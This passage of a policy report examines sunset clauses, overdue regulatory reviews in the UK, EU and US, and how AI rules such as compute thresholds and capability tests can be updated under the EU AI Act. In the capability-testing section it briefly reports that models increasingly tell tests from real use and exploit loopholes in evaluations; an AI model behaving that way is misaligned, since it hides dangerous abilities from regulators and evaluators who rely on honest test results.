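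Gersen also warns that controversial statutes are a small part of all temporary legislation. Scholars write about powers that governments keep renewing or that end in a court battle, and have little reason to write about those that expire unnoticed. The Institute for Government counts 15 expedited bills on Northern Ireland alone between 1995 and 2009, most of them far less well known than the laws compared here.

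Frequent renewal also makes a law more visible. Suppose 80 of 100 emergency laws end on their first expiry date, and legislatures renew the other 20 five times each. Newspapers would have 100 renewals to report but only 80 first-date expiries, even though most of the laws had ended on schedule. The numbers are invented, but most temporary laws in the Israeli data did expire.

The bias can also run the other way, because a dramatic lapse, like those of 2020 and 2026, attracts more attention than a routine extension. Court rulings make a law famous, so a list of famous laws will also exaggerate how often courts intervene. The cases here can show that an expiry date, a leak or a judgment can end a power, but not how often each does.

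Surveillance is an unusual subject too, because the government holds most of the evidence and can classify it. Legislators renewing a law on road safety or company accounts can hear from people who have seen it in operation. A law on AI would probably fall in between, because companies keep much of the evidence private but a statute could require them to disclose it before the renewal vote.

To judge the sunset paradox, researchers would also need to follow similar powers that had no expiry date. *Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation* (Lauenroth, 2025) considers two, the 2001 and 2002 authorizations for military force. Congress passed the first three days after the September 11 attacks, and presidents have since used it against groups that did not exist at the time. Congress repealed the second, which authorized the invasion of Iraq, only in December 2025. Lauenroth argues that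 expiry dates would almost certainly have narrowed the 2001 authorization over time. "Almost certainly" is too strong, given how often Congress renewed section 215 unchanged. But section 215 came up for a vote at least seven times in its first ten years, while nothing obliged Congress to vote on either authorization again.

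## Whether mandated reviews are carried out and acted on

A mandated review can correct a flawed law only if officials carry it out, finish it on time and do it well enough to tell whether the law works. Someone with the power to change the law must then act on the findings.

Failures at these four steps compound. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, reviews lead to the correction of about 41% of flawed laws (0.8⁴). For reviews alone to reach the 83% correction rate that favoured acting now in the illustrative model, each step would have to succeed more than 95% of the time. This calculation somewhat understates how often flawed laws are corrected, because a late review can still be useful and legislatures also correct laws without one. But in both the UK and the EU, fewer than half of reviews have met their deadlines.

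### The British five-year duty

The UK's main review duty covers delegated rules that affect business. Under the Small Business, Enterprise and Employment Act 2015, a minister who makes such a rule must either include a review clause or publish a statement explaining why a review would not be appropriate. The most important test is whether the rule will probably cost or save businesses more than £5 million a year, according to *Are regulations achieving their objectives?* (Gibson and Kenche, 2024). The duty does not cover acts of Parliament, so it would not apply to a UK AI act itself, though it could apply to rules that ministers later made under that act.

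The department that made the rule usually has five years to publish a post-implementation review. In the review, the department should state whether the rule has met its objectives and whether ministers should keep, change or repeal it. The Regulatory Policy Committee, an independent body that checks the government's analysis of regulations, assesses the reviews of more expensive rules.

Fewer than 40% of these reviews appear by the deadline, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *Defra improves performance on Post Implementation Reviews, but other departments lag behind* (2025). In 2023 the Office for Environmental Protection, the watchdog for environmental law, found that Defra, the environment department, had missed or delayed 49 of its 56 reviews, as reported in Local Government Lawyer's *Regulator criticises Government departments for failing to hold post-implementation reviews*.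 The other seven were not yet due. The business department had completed six environmental reviews, four of them late, and had failed to publish another six.

Defra may not have known how many reviews it was required to carry out. According to its *OEP PIR report government response*, it brought in outside lawyers to check that it had found them all.

The committee began publishing a list of each department's overdue reviews in April 2025, at the government's request. *RPC publishes league table of departments lagging on regulatory evaluation* (2025) gives the first total as 85, about the same as the number of impact assessments the committee had checked in the previous year. The later figures below come from the committee's *Post-implementation reviews* (2025) and *Progress stalls on post-implementation reviews* (2026), and from *Departments are still failing to meet their legal obligations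 to review regulations* by its chair, Stephen Gibson (2026).

| Overdue reviews | April 2025 | December 2025 | May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | 36 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Environment (Defra) | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Housing | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| All departments | 85 | 47 | 47 | 40 |

Progress slowed after December 2025 because new reviews kept falling overdue. Between May and November 2026 the transport department completed seven of its nine overdue reviews but missed the deadline for four more. It originally promised to clear its backlog by June 2025 and now promises March 2027. The housing department promised to finish by November 2026 but now expects to complete its last review in February 2027.

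The totals can also fall without a new review. The committee dropped one entry after new legislation took effect. Another entry, at the Treasury, turned out to concern a measure that a committee already examines every year.

### European reviews are common but mostly late

Most recent EU laws contain a review clause. *Review clauses in EU legislation* (Hahnkamper-Vandenbulcke, 2024), a study for the European Parliament's research service, examined the 240 acts that the EU adopted by its ordinary legislative procedure between January 2022 and September 2024. Of these, 178 had a review clause, and 150 of those called for a full review or evaluation rather than just monitoring or a report on implementation.

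Emergency laws were much less likely to include a review clause. Hahnkamper-Vandenbulcke found that 28 of the 37 measures the EU had adopted in response to crises such as the pandemic and the war in Ukraine had none. The EU had also adopted many emergency measures without an impact assessment, so it often requires no later review of the laws it analysed least beforehand.

The study did not examine whether the European Commission, which has to carry out most of these reviews, did so. The best evidence is an older audit, the European Court of Auditors' *Ex-post review of EU legislation* (2018). It covered 133 reviews from 2013 to 2016 in four Commission departments. Of these, 49 were formal evaluations, including "fitness checks", which evaluate several related laws together. The rest included reports on how member states had applied a law.

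The Commission generally carried out the formal evaluations as the law and good practice required. It did less well with the other reviews, which its guidelines did not cover until 2017. But the auditors found that 69 of 85 reviews were late, and the average delay across the sample was just over a year. The formal evaluations were later still, by an average of more than 16 months. Some of the delay was outside the Commission's control, because member states had been slow to apply the laws or send in data.

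Legislators can also set review deadlines too early. Of the 150 recent acts requiring a full review or evaluation, 40 set the first one after only two years, although the Commission recommends allowing three to four years to collect the necessary data. Gibson and Kenche warn that a premature evaluation may be worse than none, because it uses resources and may delay a better-informed one.

Choosing when to review a law is harder for AI, because after two years there may be few incidents to examine, and after five the systems will have changed. The same problem applies to the reviews required by the EU's AI Act.

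### How American agencies avoid section 610

Section 610 of the Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980 requires US federal agencies to review certain rules within ten years of issuing them. It applies to any rule with a "significant economic impact on a substantial number of small entities", such as small businesses and local governments. Congress did not define that phrase, so each agency decides which of its own rules it has to review.

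Agencies have identified few rules for review under section 610. The Congressional Research Service's *Reexamining Rules* (2008) reports that in 1992 the Small Business Administration asked at least 83 agencies what they were doing about the section. Of the 55 that replied, only 13 had published the review plan that the law required. GAO's *Regulatory Reform* reports that only 21 of the more than 4,600 entries in the government's November 1996 list of planned regulatory work were section 610 reviews. Two years later, eight of 61 agencies listed any, and most of those were reviewing only one or two rules.

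These lists can't show how many reviews were missing, because nobody kept a record of which rules needed one. But some agencies with no reviews had said for years that many of their rules would significantly affect small businesses.

The Congressional Research Service describes several ways agencies narrowly interpreted their duty to review rules. Some set a high threshold for what counted as a significant impact. The Environmental Protection Agency decided that one rule fell below it, even though the rule would cost more than 5,000 small businesses over $5,000 each. Other agencies argued that the effect on small businesses came from the underlying statute, not the rule. Agencies also asked whether amending a rule would restart the ten-year period. If it did, they could avoid a review indefinitely by making a small change once a decade.

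An AI law could have the same weakness if it required a minister to review any definition that had become "significantly outdated", since the minister would decide which definitions were outdated. Parliament could prevent this by naming the definitions to be reviewed and setting a date for the review.

### Why officials put reviews off

Gibson and Kenche give three reasons why governments neglect reviews. Ministers and officials advance their careers by launching new policies, not by checking old ones. Reviews are never urgent, so other work takes priority when staff are short, especially as a review may find that nothing needs changing, or may identify a change that Parliament has no time to make. A review may also reveal a mistake by the minister or a colleague.

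British departments face no penalty for missing a review deadline. Somebody could take them to court, but few people have both a reason to sue and the money to do it.

This account is plausible and fits Gratton and colleagues' argument about Italian politicians' incentives. But Gibson and Kenche do not test it with data, and Gibson's committee has spent years pressing departments to do more reviews. The reasons Gibson and Kenche give also apply to every department, so they can't explain why Defra cleared its backlog while the housing department made no progress.

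Officials tend to blame other demands on their time. In 2023 the environment secretary, Thérèse Coffey, told Parliament that Defra had put leaving the EU and the pandemic first, but she called the missing reviews "unacceptable" (Parallel Parliament, 2023). *Reexamining Regulations* (2007) reports that American agencies told GAO their biggest obstacle was finding time and staff. Those pressures are real, but British departments still had 85 overdue reviews two years after Coffey's statement.

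### Whether a review can judge the law

A review done on time is of little use if nobody collected the right data from the start. Departments are supposed to plan that data collection in the original impact assessment, but the Regulatory Policy Committee has rated more than one in five of these plans as weak or very weak.

The EU auditors found similar gaps. Only just over half of the reviews they examined fully described how the Commission had collected and analysed its data, and just over a third explained why it had chosen that method. More reassuringly, about two thirds of completed reviews acknowledged limits in the data, which almost any study of 28 countries has.

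A department usually reviews its own rules, which gives it a reason to judge them successful. For example, Britain's review of the compulsory 5p charge for plastic bags counted increased sales of sturdier "bags for life" as a sign of success. But each of those bags does more environmental damage than a thin one, so the charge could have increased environmental damage overall. The committee rated the review "not fit for purpose".

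In that case the committee could catch the error, but it sees only reviews of rules above a cost threshold. Defra published 64 reviews between the start of 2023 and February 2025, and the committee checked ten. The other 54 may have been good, but a department clearing a large backlog is tempted to do quick, superficial reviews, and counts of overdue reviews don't measure the quality of those completed.

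Gibson and Kenche point out that a rule that was not worth introducing may still be worth keeping. Suppose Australian companies spend heavily on systems for reporting AI incidents, and a review finds that the reports have not justified the expense. Repeal would not recover that money, so to decide whether to keep the requirement, Parliament would need to compare the future cost of running the systems with the value of future reports.

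### Findings that nobody acts on

The last step, acting on a review's findings, is the hardest to measure. The Regulatory Policy Committee said in 2021 that British reviews lead to changes "very rarely", even when departments do them properly. Its *From review to reform* (2026) describes many cases in which a department's own review made a well-supported recommendation to amend a rule and nobody followed it up. The committee does not say how many, so there is no British figure for this step.

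Governments sometimes decide before a review is complete. The UK government decided in February 2021 to double the plastic bag charge to 10p and extend it to small shops, then completed the review of the original charge in May.

Of the 88 completed EU reviews in the 2018 audit, 79 set out a clear outcome or next steps. But within six months of publication, the European Parliament had taken up only 17 of 77 reports, and the Council, which represents member states' governments, had taken up 27. Either may have used more of the reports later, so these figures may understate the reports' influence.

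In the auditors' best-known example, the Commission acknowledged in a November 2013 review that the official car emissions test might not reflect real driving, so cars could pollute more than the limits allowed. An impact assessment for a new emissions law, published two months later, did not take the finding into account. The Volkswagen emissions scandal broke in September 2015. Using the review might have led to a better test sooner, but it could not have prevented the fraud, because Volkswagen had already been selling cars with cheating software for years.

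Since 2013 the Commission has promised to "evaluate first", which means reviewing an existing law before proposing to revise it. According to its own scrutiny board, compliance rose from 50% of impact assessments in 2016 to almost 90% of relevant initiatives in 2022. Much of this compliance is weaker than the figures suggest, because they include evaluations that officials carry out alongside the impact assessment for the new law. Officials may then look for evidence that supports a change they already want. In the two such cases that the auditors could examine in full, the timing had made the evaluation less useful.

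Nine US agencies told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that they had completed more than 1,300 reviews between 2001 and 2006. Mandated reviews most often led to no change, while reviews that agencies chose to do more often led to new studies or amended rules.

This doesn't show that voluntary reviews are better at finding faults. Agencies tend to start a voluntary review when a company complains or an industry changes, so they already suspect a problem. A compulsory review falls due whether or not there is a problem. For example, one branch of the agriculture department completed 11 section 610 reviews and changed nothing. In nine cases it explained that it had already amended the rules "numerous times" in the previous ten years, which would mean the rules were up to date when it reviewed them.

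Voluntary and compulsory reviews could therefore complement each other, with voluntary reviews addressing known problems and compulsory ones covering rules that have been forgotten. Compulsory reviews may achieve less when they are frequent. Officials at two agencies told GAO that reviews every year or two left too little time to see the effects of the last change. The same concern applies to annual review duties, such as the one California has set for its AI law.

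A 1996 law requires American banking regulators to review their rules every ten years. GAO's *Bank Regulatory Reviews* (2026) finds that it is hard to tell whether the reviews have been effective, partly because the regulators have no documented procedure for deciding when a problem needs action. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has called past rounds "underwhelming" because they did not reduce the burden on banks, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Bowman* (2025). Her test is one-sided, since a good review might conclude that a burdensome rule was worth keeping.

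### What gets reviews done

The British backlog fell by 38 in the eight months after the committee published its first list, and Transport and Defra accounted for 36 of that fall. The housing department appeared on the same list and completed nothing. Publicity may have contributed to the fall, but the committee's chair also wrote to the heads of the eight departments with the largest backlogs and obtained promises from most of them. The effect of the list therefore can't be separated from that of the letters, and there was no similar group of departments that received neither to use as a comparison.

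Defra's recovery began two years before the list. After the environmental watchdog publicly criticised Defra, Coffey promised Parliament that the department would clear its backlog by the end of 2024. Defra set a deadline for each review, built a tracking system and had its most senior officials monitor progress. It published 25 reviews in 2023 and 37 in 2024. It missed Coffey's target, but had no overdue reviews by November 2026. The simplest explanation is that the criticism gave senior officials a reason to act and their attention got the reviews finished.

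Oversight by an outside body may not be enough to get reviews done. GAO reported in 1997, 1998 and 1999 that agencies were neglecting section 610, and the Congressional Research Service found little sign of improvement in 2008. Neither body could force agencies to act, but Britain's environmental watchdog could not force Defra to act either. The watchdog may have had more effect because it named one department, whose minister then had to answer to Parliament.

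Australia's Office of Impact Analysis publishes a list of the reviews due from each department, and the prime minister follows up with ministers who are late. Gibson and Kenche report that departments complete close to 100% of required reviews. That figure appears to come from a conversation with the head of the office, who has an interest in the system's reputation. Australia also requires reviews of fewer rules, which makes a high completion rate easier to achieve.

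Even so, one part of the Australian system suits hurried laws. A department that skips the impact analysis for a rule, or produces an inadequate one, has to review the rule later. After an inadequate analysis, the deadline is two years instead of the usual five. If ministers rushed through the AI reporting duty with a poor analysis, they would have to examine the duty's effects sooner. The EU's emergency laws follow nearly the opposite pattern.

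A stronger penalty would be to let a rule expire if nobody reviews it. From 2010, Britain's coalition government used a version of this, with a review due within about five years and an expiry date no more than seven years after the rule took effect. Gibson and Kenche do not report how many departments met those deadlines.

A later British government tried the same threat on a much larger scale. In 2022 it proposed letting all the EU law Britain had kept after Brexit expire at the end of 2023 unless ministers decided otherwise. It first counted about 2,400 such laws and later nearly 4,000. Members of Parliament objected that officials could not review so many in time, and that businesses would not know which rules would survive. In May 2023 the government cut the list to about 600, almost all defunct or duplicated elsewhere, and dropped the deadline for the rest. Threatening a few important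 rules with expiry might work better, because officials could review them all in time.

Making a law lapse whenever its evaluation is missing could be risky. In the earlier model, if 60% of evaluations missed the date, as in the UK, this conditional sunset would lose about 4.1 a month in benefits from sound laws and gain only 1.5 by ending flawed ones. It would do better than a permanent law only if fewer than 5% of evaluations were missing. The threat of expiry would probably make departments more punctual, but they would have to raise the share of evaluations completed on time from under 40% to more than 95%.

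British ministers have also considered a milder penalty, under which a department's new proposals would face extra scrutiny if it had overdue reviews. This would not endanger any good law, but departments can often choose whether to promise a review, and the penalty would give them a reason to promise fewer.

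## Updating AI rules without passing a new law

A review may recommend a change that the legislature has no time to make. Legislatures can reduce this problem by putting only the main duties in the statute and letting other bodies set and update thresholds, lists and test methods without a new law.

When a law leaves the details to standards and guidance, companies may not know how to comply until somebody has written them. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, therefore assess all of a country's laws, standards and guidance, not just its best-known statute.

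### Who can change what

The EU's AI Act of 2024 relies on four main routes:

| Route | What it settles | Who writes it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated act | The compute threshold and the list of high-risk uses | European Commission | European Parliament or Council |
| Guidelines | How the Commission interprets the act | European Commission | Nobody in advance, but courts can disagree later |
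| Code of practice | How makers of general-purpose models can comply | Independent experts, after hearing companies and other groups | The Commission can reject it, and companies can refuse to sign |
| Technical standard | Methods of testing and documenting high-risk systems | European standards bodies | Their members, or the Commission by not recognising it |

A delegated act changes the text of the law. Once the Commission adopts one, the Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. If neither objects, the change takes effect. The Commission's power to adopt these acts lasts five years from August 2024. Under a typical sunset clause, the power would then expire unless lawmakers renewed it, but this power renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal.

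The other routes have no fixed timetable. The first code of practice for general-purpose models took more than nine months to write and appeared in July 2025, about ten weeks after the act's deadline. Standards often take years, because committees from many countries have to agree on the text.

An American agency normally publishes a proposed rule, invites comments, answers the important ones and issues a final version. The White House reviews major drafts, Congress can cancel the final rule, and companies can challenge it in court. Only California's legislature can change the compute threshold in the state's AI law, though a state department will recommend changes each year.

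### How quickly agencies write rules

Many American lawyers believe that rulemaking has "ossified" because courts, presidents and Congress have burdened agencies with so many requirements since the mid-1970s. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) checked this against rules proposed for public comment between 1950 and 1990 by the Department of the Interior, which manages national parks and protects endangered species.

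Before 1976, the department finished about 90% of these rules within a year of proposing them. Afterwards, it finished about 65% within a year and needed two years to reach 90%. Fewer than 1% of all its rules took five years or more. Its yearly output rose by over 50% between the two periods, and the share of proposals it completed barely changed (88%, compared with 89%).

So rulemaking slowed but did not stop. Some of the extra time may have gone into better explanations. The National Park Service's average final rule grew from about 850 words to about 4,000, partly because the service started answering comments properly. An earlier study, *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee, 2010), found little sign of ossification in data covering all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006.

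The law professor Richard Pierce disputes this in the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, citing a "veritable army" of agency specialists who see ossification as a source of serious problems. Their opinions don't measure delay, but they may know about rules that agencies never dared to propose, which the Yackees' data cannot include.

Both sides may be partly right, because estimates of how long rulemaking takes depend on which rules researchers count and when they start timing. A Public Citizen study, which Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) summarises, covered only rules with large economic effects and timed them from when an agency first listed its plan. Another study, described in The Regulatory Review, measured how long the Interior Department took to produce a draft rule after Congress passed the statute.

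| Start and end | Rules covered | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal to final rule | Interior Department, 1976–1990 | 65% within a year, 90% within two |
| First listing to final rule | Rules with large economic effects | About 2.5 years on average, almost four at the Environmental Protection Agency |
| Statute to draft rule | Interior Department, narrow grants of power | Median of just over a year |
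| Statute to draft rule | Interior Department, broad grants of power | Median of many years |

Even a fairly prompt rule may therefore take about two years from statute to final text, which is no faster than many bills. Delegation saves time mainly because a rule doesn't need a majority or a slot in the parliamentary timetable, and an agency can work on several rules at once.

Agencies also leave many of their powers unused. Yackee and Yackee (2016), in *From Legislation to Regulation*, found that agencies issued binding rules under only about 40% of the statutory authorisations they studied. Agencies were more likely to act if Congress set a deadline or ordered a rule instead of merely allowing one. They still disobeyed a sizeable minority of the direct orders. Leaving a power unused can be harmless, since Congress may have granted it just in case. But if a regulator never uses its power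 to update an AI threshold, the threshold stays as fixed as it would be without that power.

### What a deadline does to a rule

Gersen and O'Connell's *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (2008) found that deadlines make American agencies act only modestly sooner. Congress sets deadlines mostly for important rules and for a handful of agencies, so comparing rules with and without them could understate their effect if important rules would otherwise take longest.

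Agencies facing a deadline also move staff from other rules to the one that is due. They more often issue an "interim final rule", which takes effect before they have considered public comments. A regulator with six months to update an AI threshold might do the same, and so miss a mistake that an engineer could have pointed out in a comment.

In court, a deadline can help or hurt the agency. Many courts excuse an agency for skipping a required procedure when a deadline left it short of time, and some review the substance of its rule less strictly. In other cases, a deadline makes a lawsuit more likely to proceed and the agency more likely to lose. If Congress sets no deadline, agencies must still act "within a reasonable time", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay*, but that requirement is much harder to enforce than a deadline.

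*Setting the Regulatory Agenda* (Bertelli and Doherty 2019) reports that agencies regularly miss their rulemaking deadlines and never issue some of the required rules. Agencies missed many of the deadlines for the Dodd-Frank financial rules, for example. Courts can sometimes force a late agency to act. Mastrodimos (2023) cites a 2013 case in which a federal court made the Food and Drug Administration comply with its rulemaking deadlines.

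American agencies can make rules faster by skipping advance comment if they have "good cause", and the Congressional Research Service (2016) notes that they often do. If a court later finds the cause inadequate, the agency may have to start again. *Organizational Process, Rulemaking Pace, and the Shadow of Judicial Review* examined rules with large economic effects and found that agencies also finished sooner when they closely involved more types of staff. But it warns that finishing sooner is "not without cost", and links that cost to court review.

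### The compute threshold

The compute threshold is the number that regulators are most likely to need to update. The AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. It presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). California's threshold is 10²⁶ operations.

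Developers can calculate this figure before training ends. A company using 10,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would pass 10²⁵ operations after about 29 days. It would need 100,000 such chips to pass 10²⁶ in the same time. A regulator can therefore know which models to watch before anyone has used them.

The number of models above each threshold is harder to establish, because companies seldom publish their training figures and outsiders have to estimate them. Epoch AI, a research group, keeps the best-known database. According to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a compliance website, the database listed 12 notable models above 10²⁵ in April 2026. But Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) reports a count of over 30 a month later. Companies can't have trained that many in a month, so the two counts probably use different definitions. The higher count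 is the more plausible minimum, since Epoch AI had already identified more than 30 such models by mid-2025. For 10²⁶, Epoch AI projected in 2025 that about ten notable models would pass it by 2026 and over 200 by 2030.

If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, close to the long-term trend, they go from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ in about 20 months. California's higher fixed threshold would therefore start to cover models that are no longer unusual less than two years after a 10²⁵ threshold does.

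At the same rate of growth, if officials based a threshold on the largest models when they started writing a rule, and the rule took two and a half years to write, the threshold would be too low by a factor of 32 when they finished. For a European delegated act that took a year to prepare and three months to clear the Parliament and Council, it would be too low by a factor of about six. Officials can allow for expected growth, but then the threshold depends on a forecast.

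The AI Act requires the Commission to change the threshold for systemic risk "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art (ai-act-law.eu), but the Commission decides when that is. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (February 2026) reported on an internal note that made reviewing the threshold a priority for 2026 and gave low priority to the act's other criteria for systemic risk.

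Changing the computation threshold can't correct both of its errors at once. Raising it would exempt ordinary models that use a lot of computation, but also dangerous models that were trained efficiently. Lowering it would cover those efficient models, along with many more harmless ones.

A legislature could instead define the threshold relative to the largest known training run, for instance as a tenth of its size. The threshold would then update without a new rule. But the law would stop covering a model once a rival trained a large enough one, even though the first model had not become any safer.

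### Ability gained after training

A model can also become more capable without more training. Developers increasingly let models use extra computation to work through intermediate steps before giving an answer. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2026 finds that this has produced particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, programming and science.

Suppose a model took 8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, just under the European threshold. Its developer then lets it use 100 times as much computation on each difficult question. The model may now solve problems it couldn't solve before, but it stays below the threshold because its training total hasn't changed.

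Also counting the computation used to answer questions would not fix this. A popular chatbot that handles a billion easy questions may use far more in total than a model that works for a week on one dangerous problem. A better measure would be the most computation a model can usefully apply to a single task. But customers may control how much computation the model uses, and they may find better ways to use it months after release.

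Refinements made after the initial training cause a similar problem. Both laws count the computation used for further training, but a modest amount of it can make a model much more capable. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, concludes that rules tied only to the scale of training are "likely to be incomplete".

### Regulating large developers instead

A law can also apply only to companies above a certain size. California combines a size threshold with a compute threshold, reserving its heaviest duties for developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. Company size doesn't depend on how efficiently engineers train a model, and it is easy to check from the company's accounts.

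A revenue threshold would not cover a new company that had raised billions from investors but had nothing to sell yet. A threshold based on AI research and development spending would cover that company, and would count the cost of experiments and of running models as well as training them. Neither threshold would cover a small firm that turned a freely available model into something dangerous. Both could cover a large company whose models were harmless, unless the law also required some sign of capability, as California's does.

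### Testing what models can do

Capability tests come closest to measuring what legislators care about, and the AI Act already gives them a role. A company whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model's capabilities don't present a systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as presenting a systemic risk. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

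How a law combines a compute threshold with a test greatly affects how many dangerous models it covers. Suppose that five models out of 100 are dangerous, that four of those five are above the threshold, and that the test detects 80% of dangerous models. If the law covers only models that exceed the threshold and also fail the test, it will catch about 3.2 of the five. If it covers models that meet either condition, it will catch about 4.8, but somebody has to test all the models below the threshold too. The AI Act allows the second approach through designation, but only if officials have a reason to look at a smaller model.

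Real tests may be less reliable than that. The *International AI Safety Report* finds that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability can go undetected. The result also depends on how much computation and which tools the tester allows. If a rule covered "models that pass this test" without specifying those conditions, a company could avoid the rule by choosing conditions under which its model fails. Testing also usually happens after the company has paid for much of the training, because there must be a model to test.

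### Rules that wait for a capability

A legislature can create a duty that starts only when a measured capability appears. For example, a law might require every developer of similar models to restrict access to them once any model can give a beginner substantial help in making a biological weapon. Several AI companies already have voluntary policies of this kind. Xavier proposes the same for public bodies, with stricter controls that start automatically and a review every three or six months, but does not test how well this works.

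Such a trigger helps with the evidence dilemma because legislators don't have to guess when the danger will arrive. If it never arrives, companies bear little of the cost. The law also applies regardless of how the model became capable, whether through more training, better methods or more computation per answer.

But legislators still have to describe the capability in advance, and "substantial help" is open to dispute. A regulator could define it through a published test and replace the test when it became too easy, but then the rule would again depend on timely updates. The law also needs a default for missing results. If a duty starts only after a positive test, a company can avoid it by not testing. A safer default would treat an untested model above some size as having the capability until its developer shows otherwise.

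### Who loses control

Critics of delegation object that a threshold that looks technical can settle a political question. If the Commission raised its threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, it might free dozens of models from the extra duties. The change would take effect unless the Parliament or the Council blocked it within a few months, and the Parliament would need a majority of all its members, including those absent, to do so.

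A legislature can answer this objection by delegating less. It could let the regulator move the threshold only within a set range, or let the regulator add models freely but require a vote to exempt them. The second option would make the law stricter over time by default, so it makes sense only if missing a dangerous model is much worse than regulating a harmless one.

Industry influence is harder to deal with. AI companies employ most of the people who understand the systems and can afford to send them to committee meetings for years, which a small charity usually can't. Keeping the details in the statute doesn't solve this, because legislatures hear from the same lobbyists. Published drafts and public comments at least let outsiders see what companies asked for, and a regulator with its own testing staff depends less on what companies tell it. These measures help less with technical standards,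 which committees write largely in private.

### Rules in court

Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that an American system for approving AI models would need new legislation. Under the "major questions doctrine", US courts require an agency to have clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher also warn that the procedures for making rules may be too slow for AI.

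The choice of trigger could also matter in court. Mark and Scher point out that safety tests mostly examine text, so a court might decide that a compulsory test regulates the content of speech. The government would then have to show that the test was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A compute threshold does not depend on what a model writes, so it should be easier to defend, even though it is a worse measure of danger.

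They still expect carefully written approval rules to survive. They advise setting clear standards, deciding promptly, allowing appeals to a court and making the government justify each refusal. Congress could also reduce the risk by stating in the statute that the agency may change the threshold, and on what grounds.

### When the details arrive late

A statute that depends on technical standards can stall if the standards bodies are slow. The EU, for example, postponed duties for high-risk systems because standards were missing. Supporters of delegation can reply that this calls for a better fallback, not a return to fixed rules. The AI Act's fallback is to let the Commission write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies fail to deliver, but this also takes time.

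Making a duty wait for its standard lets the committee that writes the standard decide when the law starts, and some of its members may work for companies that would prefer a later date. Still, the wait seems fair to companies, which would otherwise have to guess how to comply. A legislature can keep the committee from controlling the start date by putting a simple first version of the standard in the statute. Australia's reporting law could begin with a short list of incidents, such as an AI agent entering a computer system without permission, and let the regulator add to it or replace it. Companies would then have a list to follow even if the regulator did nothing.

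## The EU AI Act: adoption, postponement and review

The EU spent more than three years making the AI Act, then amended it days before the first duties for high-risk systems were due to start. Officials had prepared some parts of the act for years, while negotiators wrote others in months, which allows a rough comparison of slow and fast drafting within a single law.

### How the act was written

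The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published its draft of the AI Act on 21 April 2021. By then it had consulted an expert group, issued a white paper and carried out an impact assessment. The draft treated AI systems much like other products that can hurt people. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set requirements for "high-risk" systems. These included software that ranks job applicants or assesses borrowers, and AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

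The draft had no rules for general-purpose models, which can be used for many tasks. Member states began discussing such rules in late 2021, but their joint position of December 2022, which came days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, left most of the details for the Commission to settle later. The European Parliament added its own rules for these models in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules and asked for codes of conduct instead.

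Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023, after three days of talks. The deal included the compute threshold for models with systemic risk, which had not been in either side's formal position. The act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions start to apply on different dates over three years.

| Part of the act | In the 2021 draft? | Original start | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
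| Bans on certain uses | Partly | February 2025 | Started on time, two bans added in 2026 |
| Training staff to understand AI | No | February 2025 | Started on time, weakened in 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | No | August 2025 | Started on time |
| Telling people about chatbots and deepfakes | Yes | August 2026 | Started on time |
| Machine-readable marks on AI content | No | August 2026 | Four extra months for existing systems |
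| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring | Yes | August 2026 | Moved to December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | Yes | August 2027 | Moved to August 2028 |

The high-risk duties, which had the longest preparation, have been delayed the most, while the rules for general-purpose models, which were added late, started on schedule. This is probably due more to who must act than to how long the text took to write. One office in the Commission supervises the general-purpose rules, and relatively few companies make such models. The high-risk rules need technical standards, authorities in 27 countries, and independent bodies to check some of the products.

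Starting on time is also weak evidence of quality. The Commission could not fine makers of general-purpose models until August 2026, so nobody yet knows how well those duties will hold up if a company disputes them.

Another late addition, a duty to ensure that staff understood AI well enough, has done worse. From February 2025, it applied to every organisation that supplied AI or used it professionally, whether a bank or a bakery writing adverts with a chatbot. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), says that such a strict duty did not suit all of these organisations. They now only have to take measures that support their staff's understanding.

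Long preparation did not prevent defects either. The definition of a "safety component", which helps decide whether AI inside a product is high-risk, had been public since 2021, but legislators had to rewrite it in 2026 because companies could not tell from it whether their systems were covered.

### Duties without standards

Many of the high-risk requirements are general. For example, a system must have "an appropriate level of accuracy". A company selling software that ranks job applicants has to work out how many good candidates the software may wrongly reject, and whether it makes more mistakes with some groups than with others. A European standard would give the company a method, and a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply. Without a standard, the company has to devise its own test and hope the regulator accepts it.

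The Commission asked the European standards bodies for these documents in May 2023, before the act was final, and wanted them by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that date. Member states were also slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

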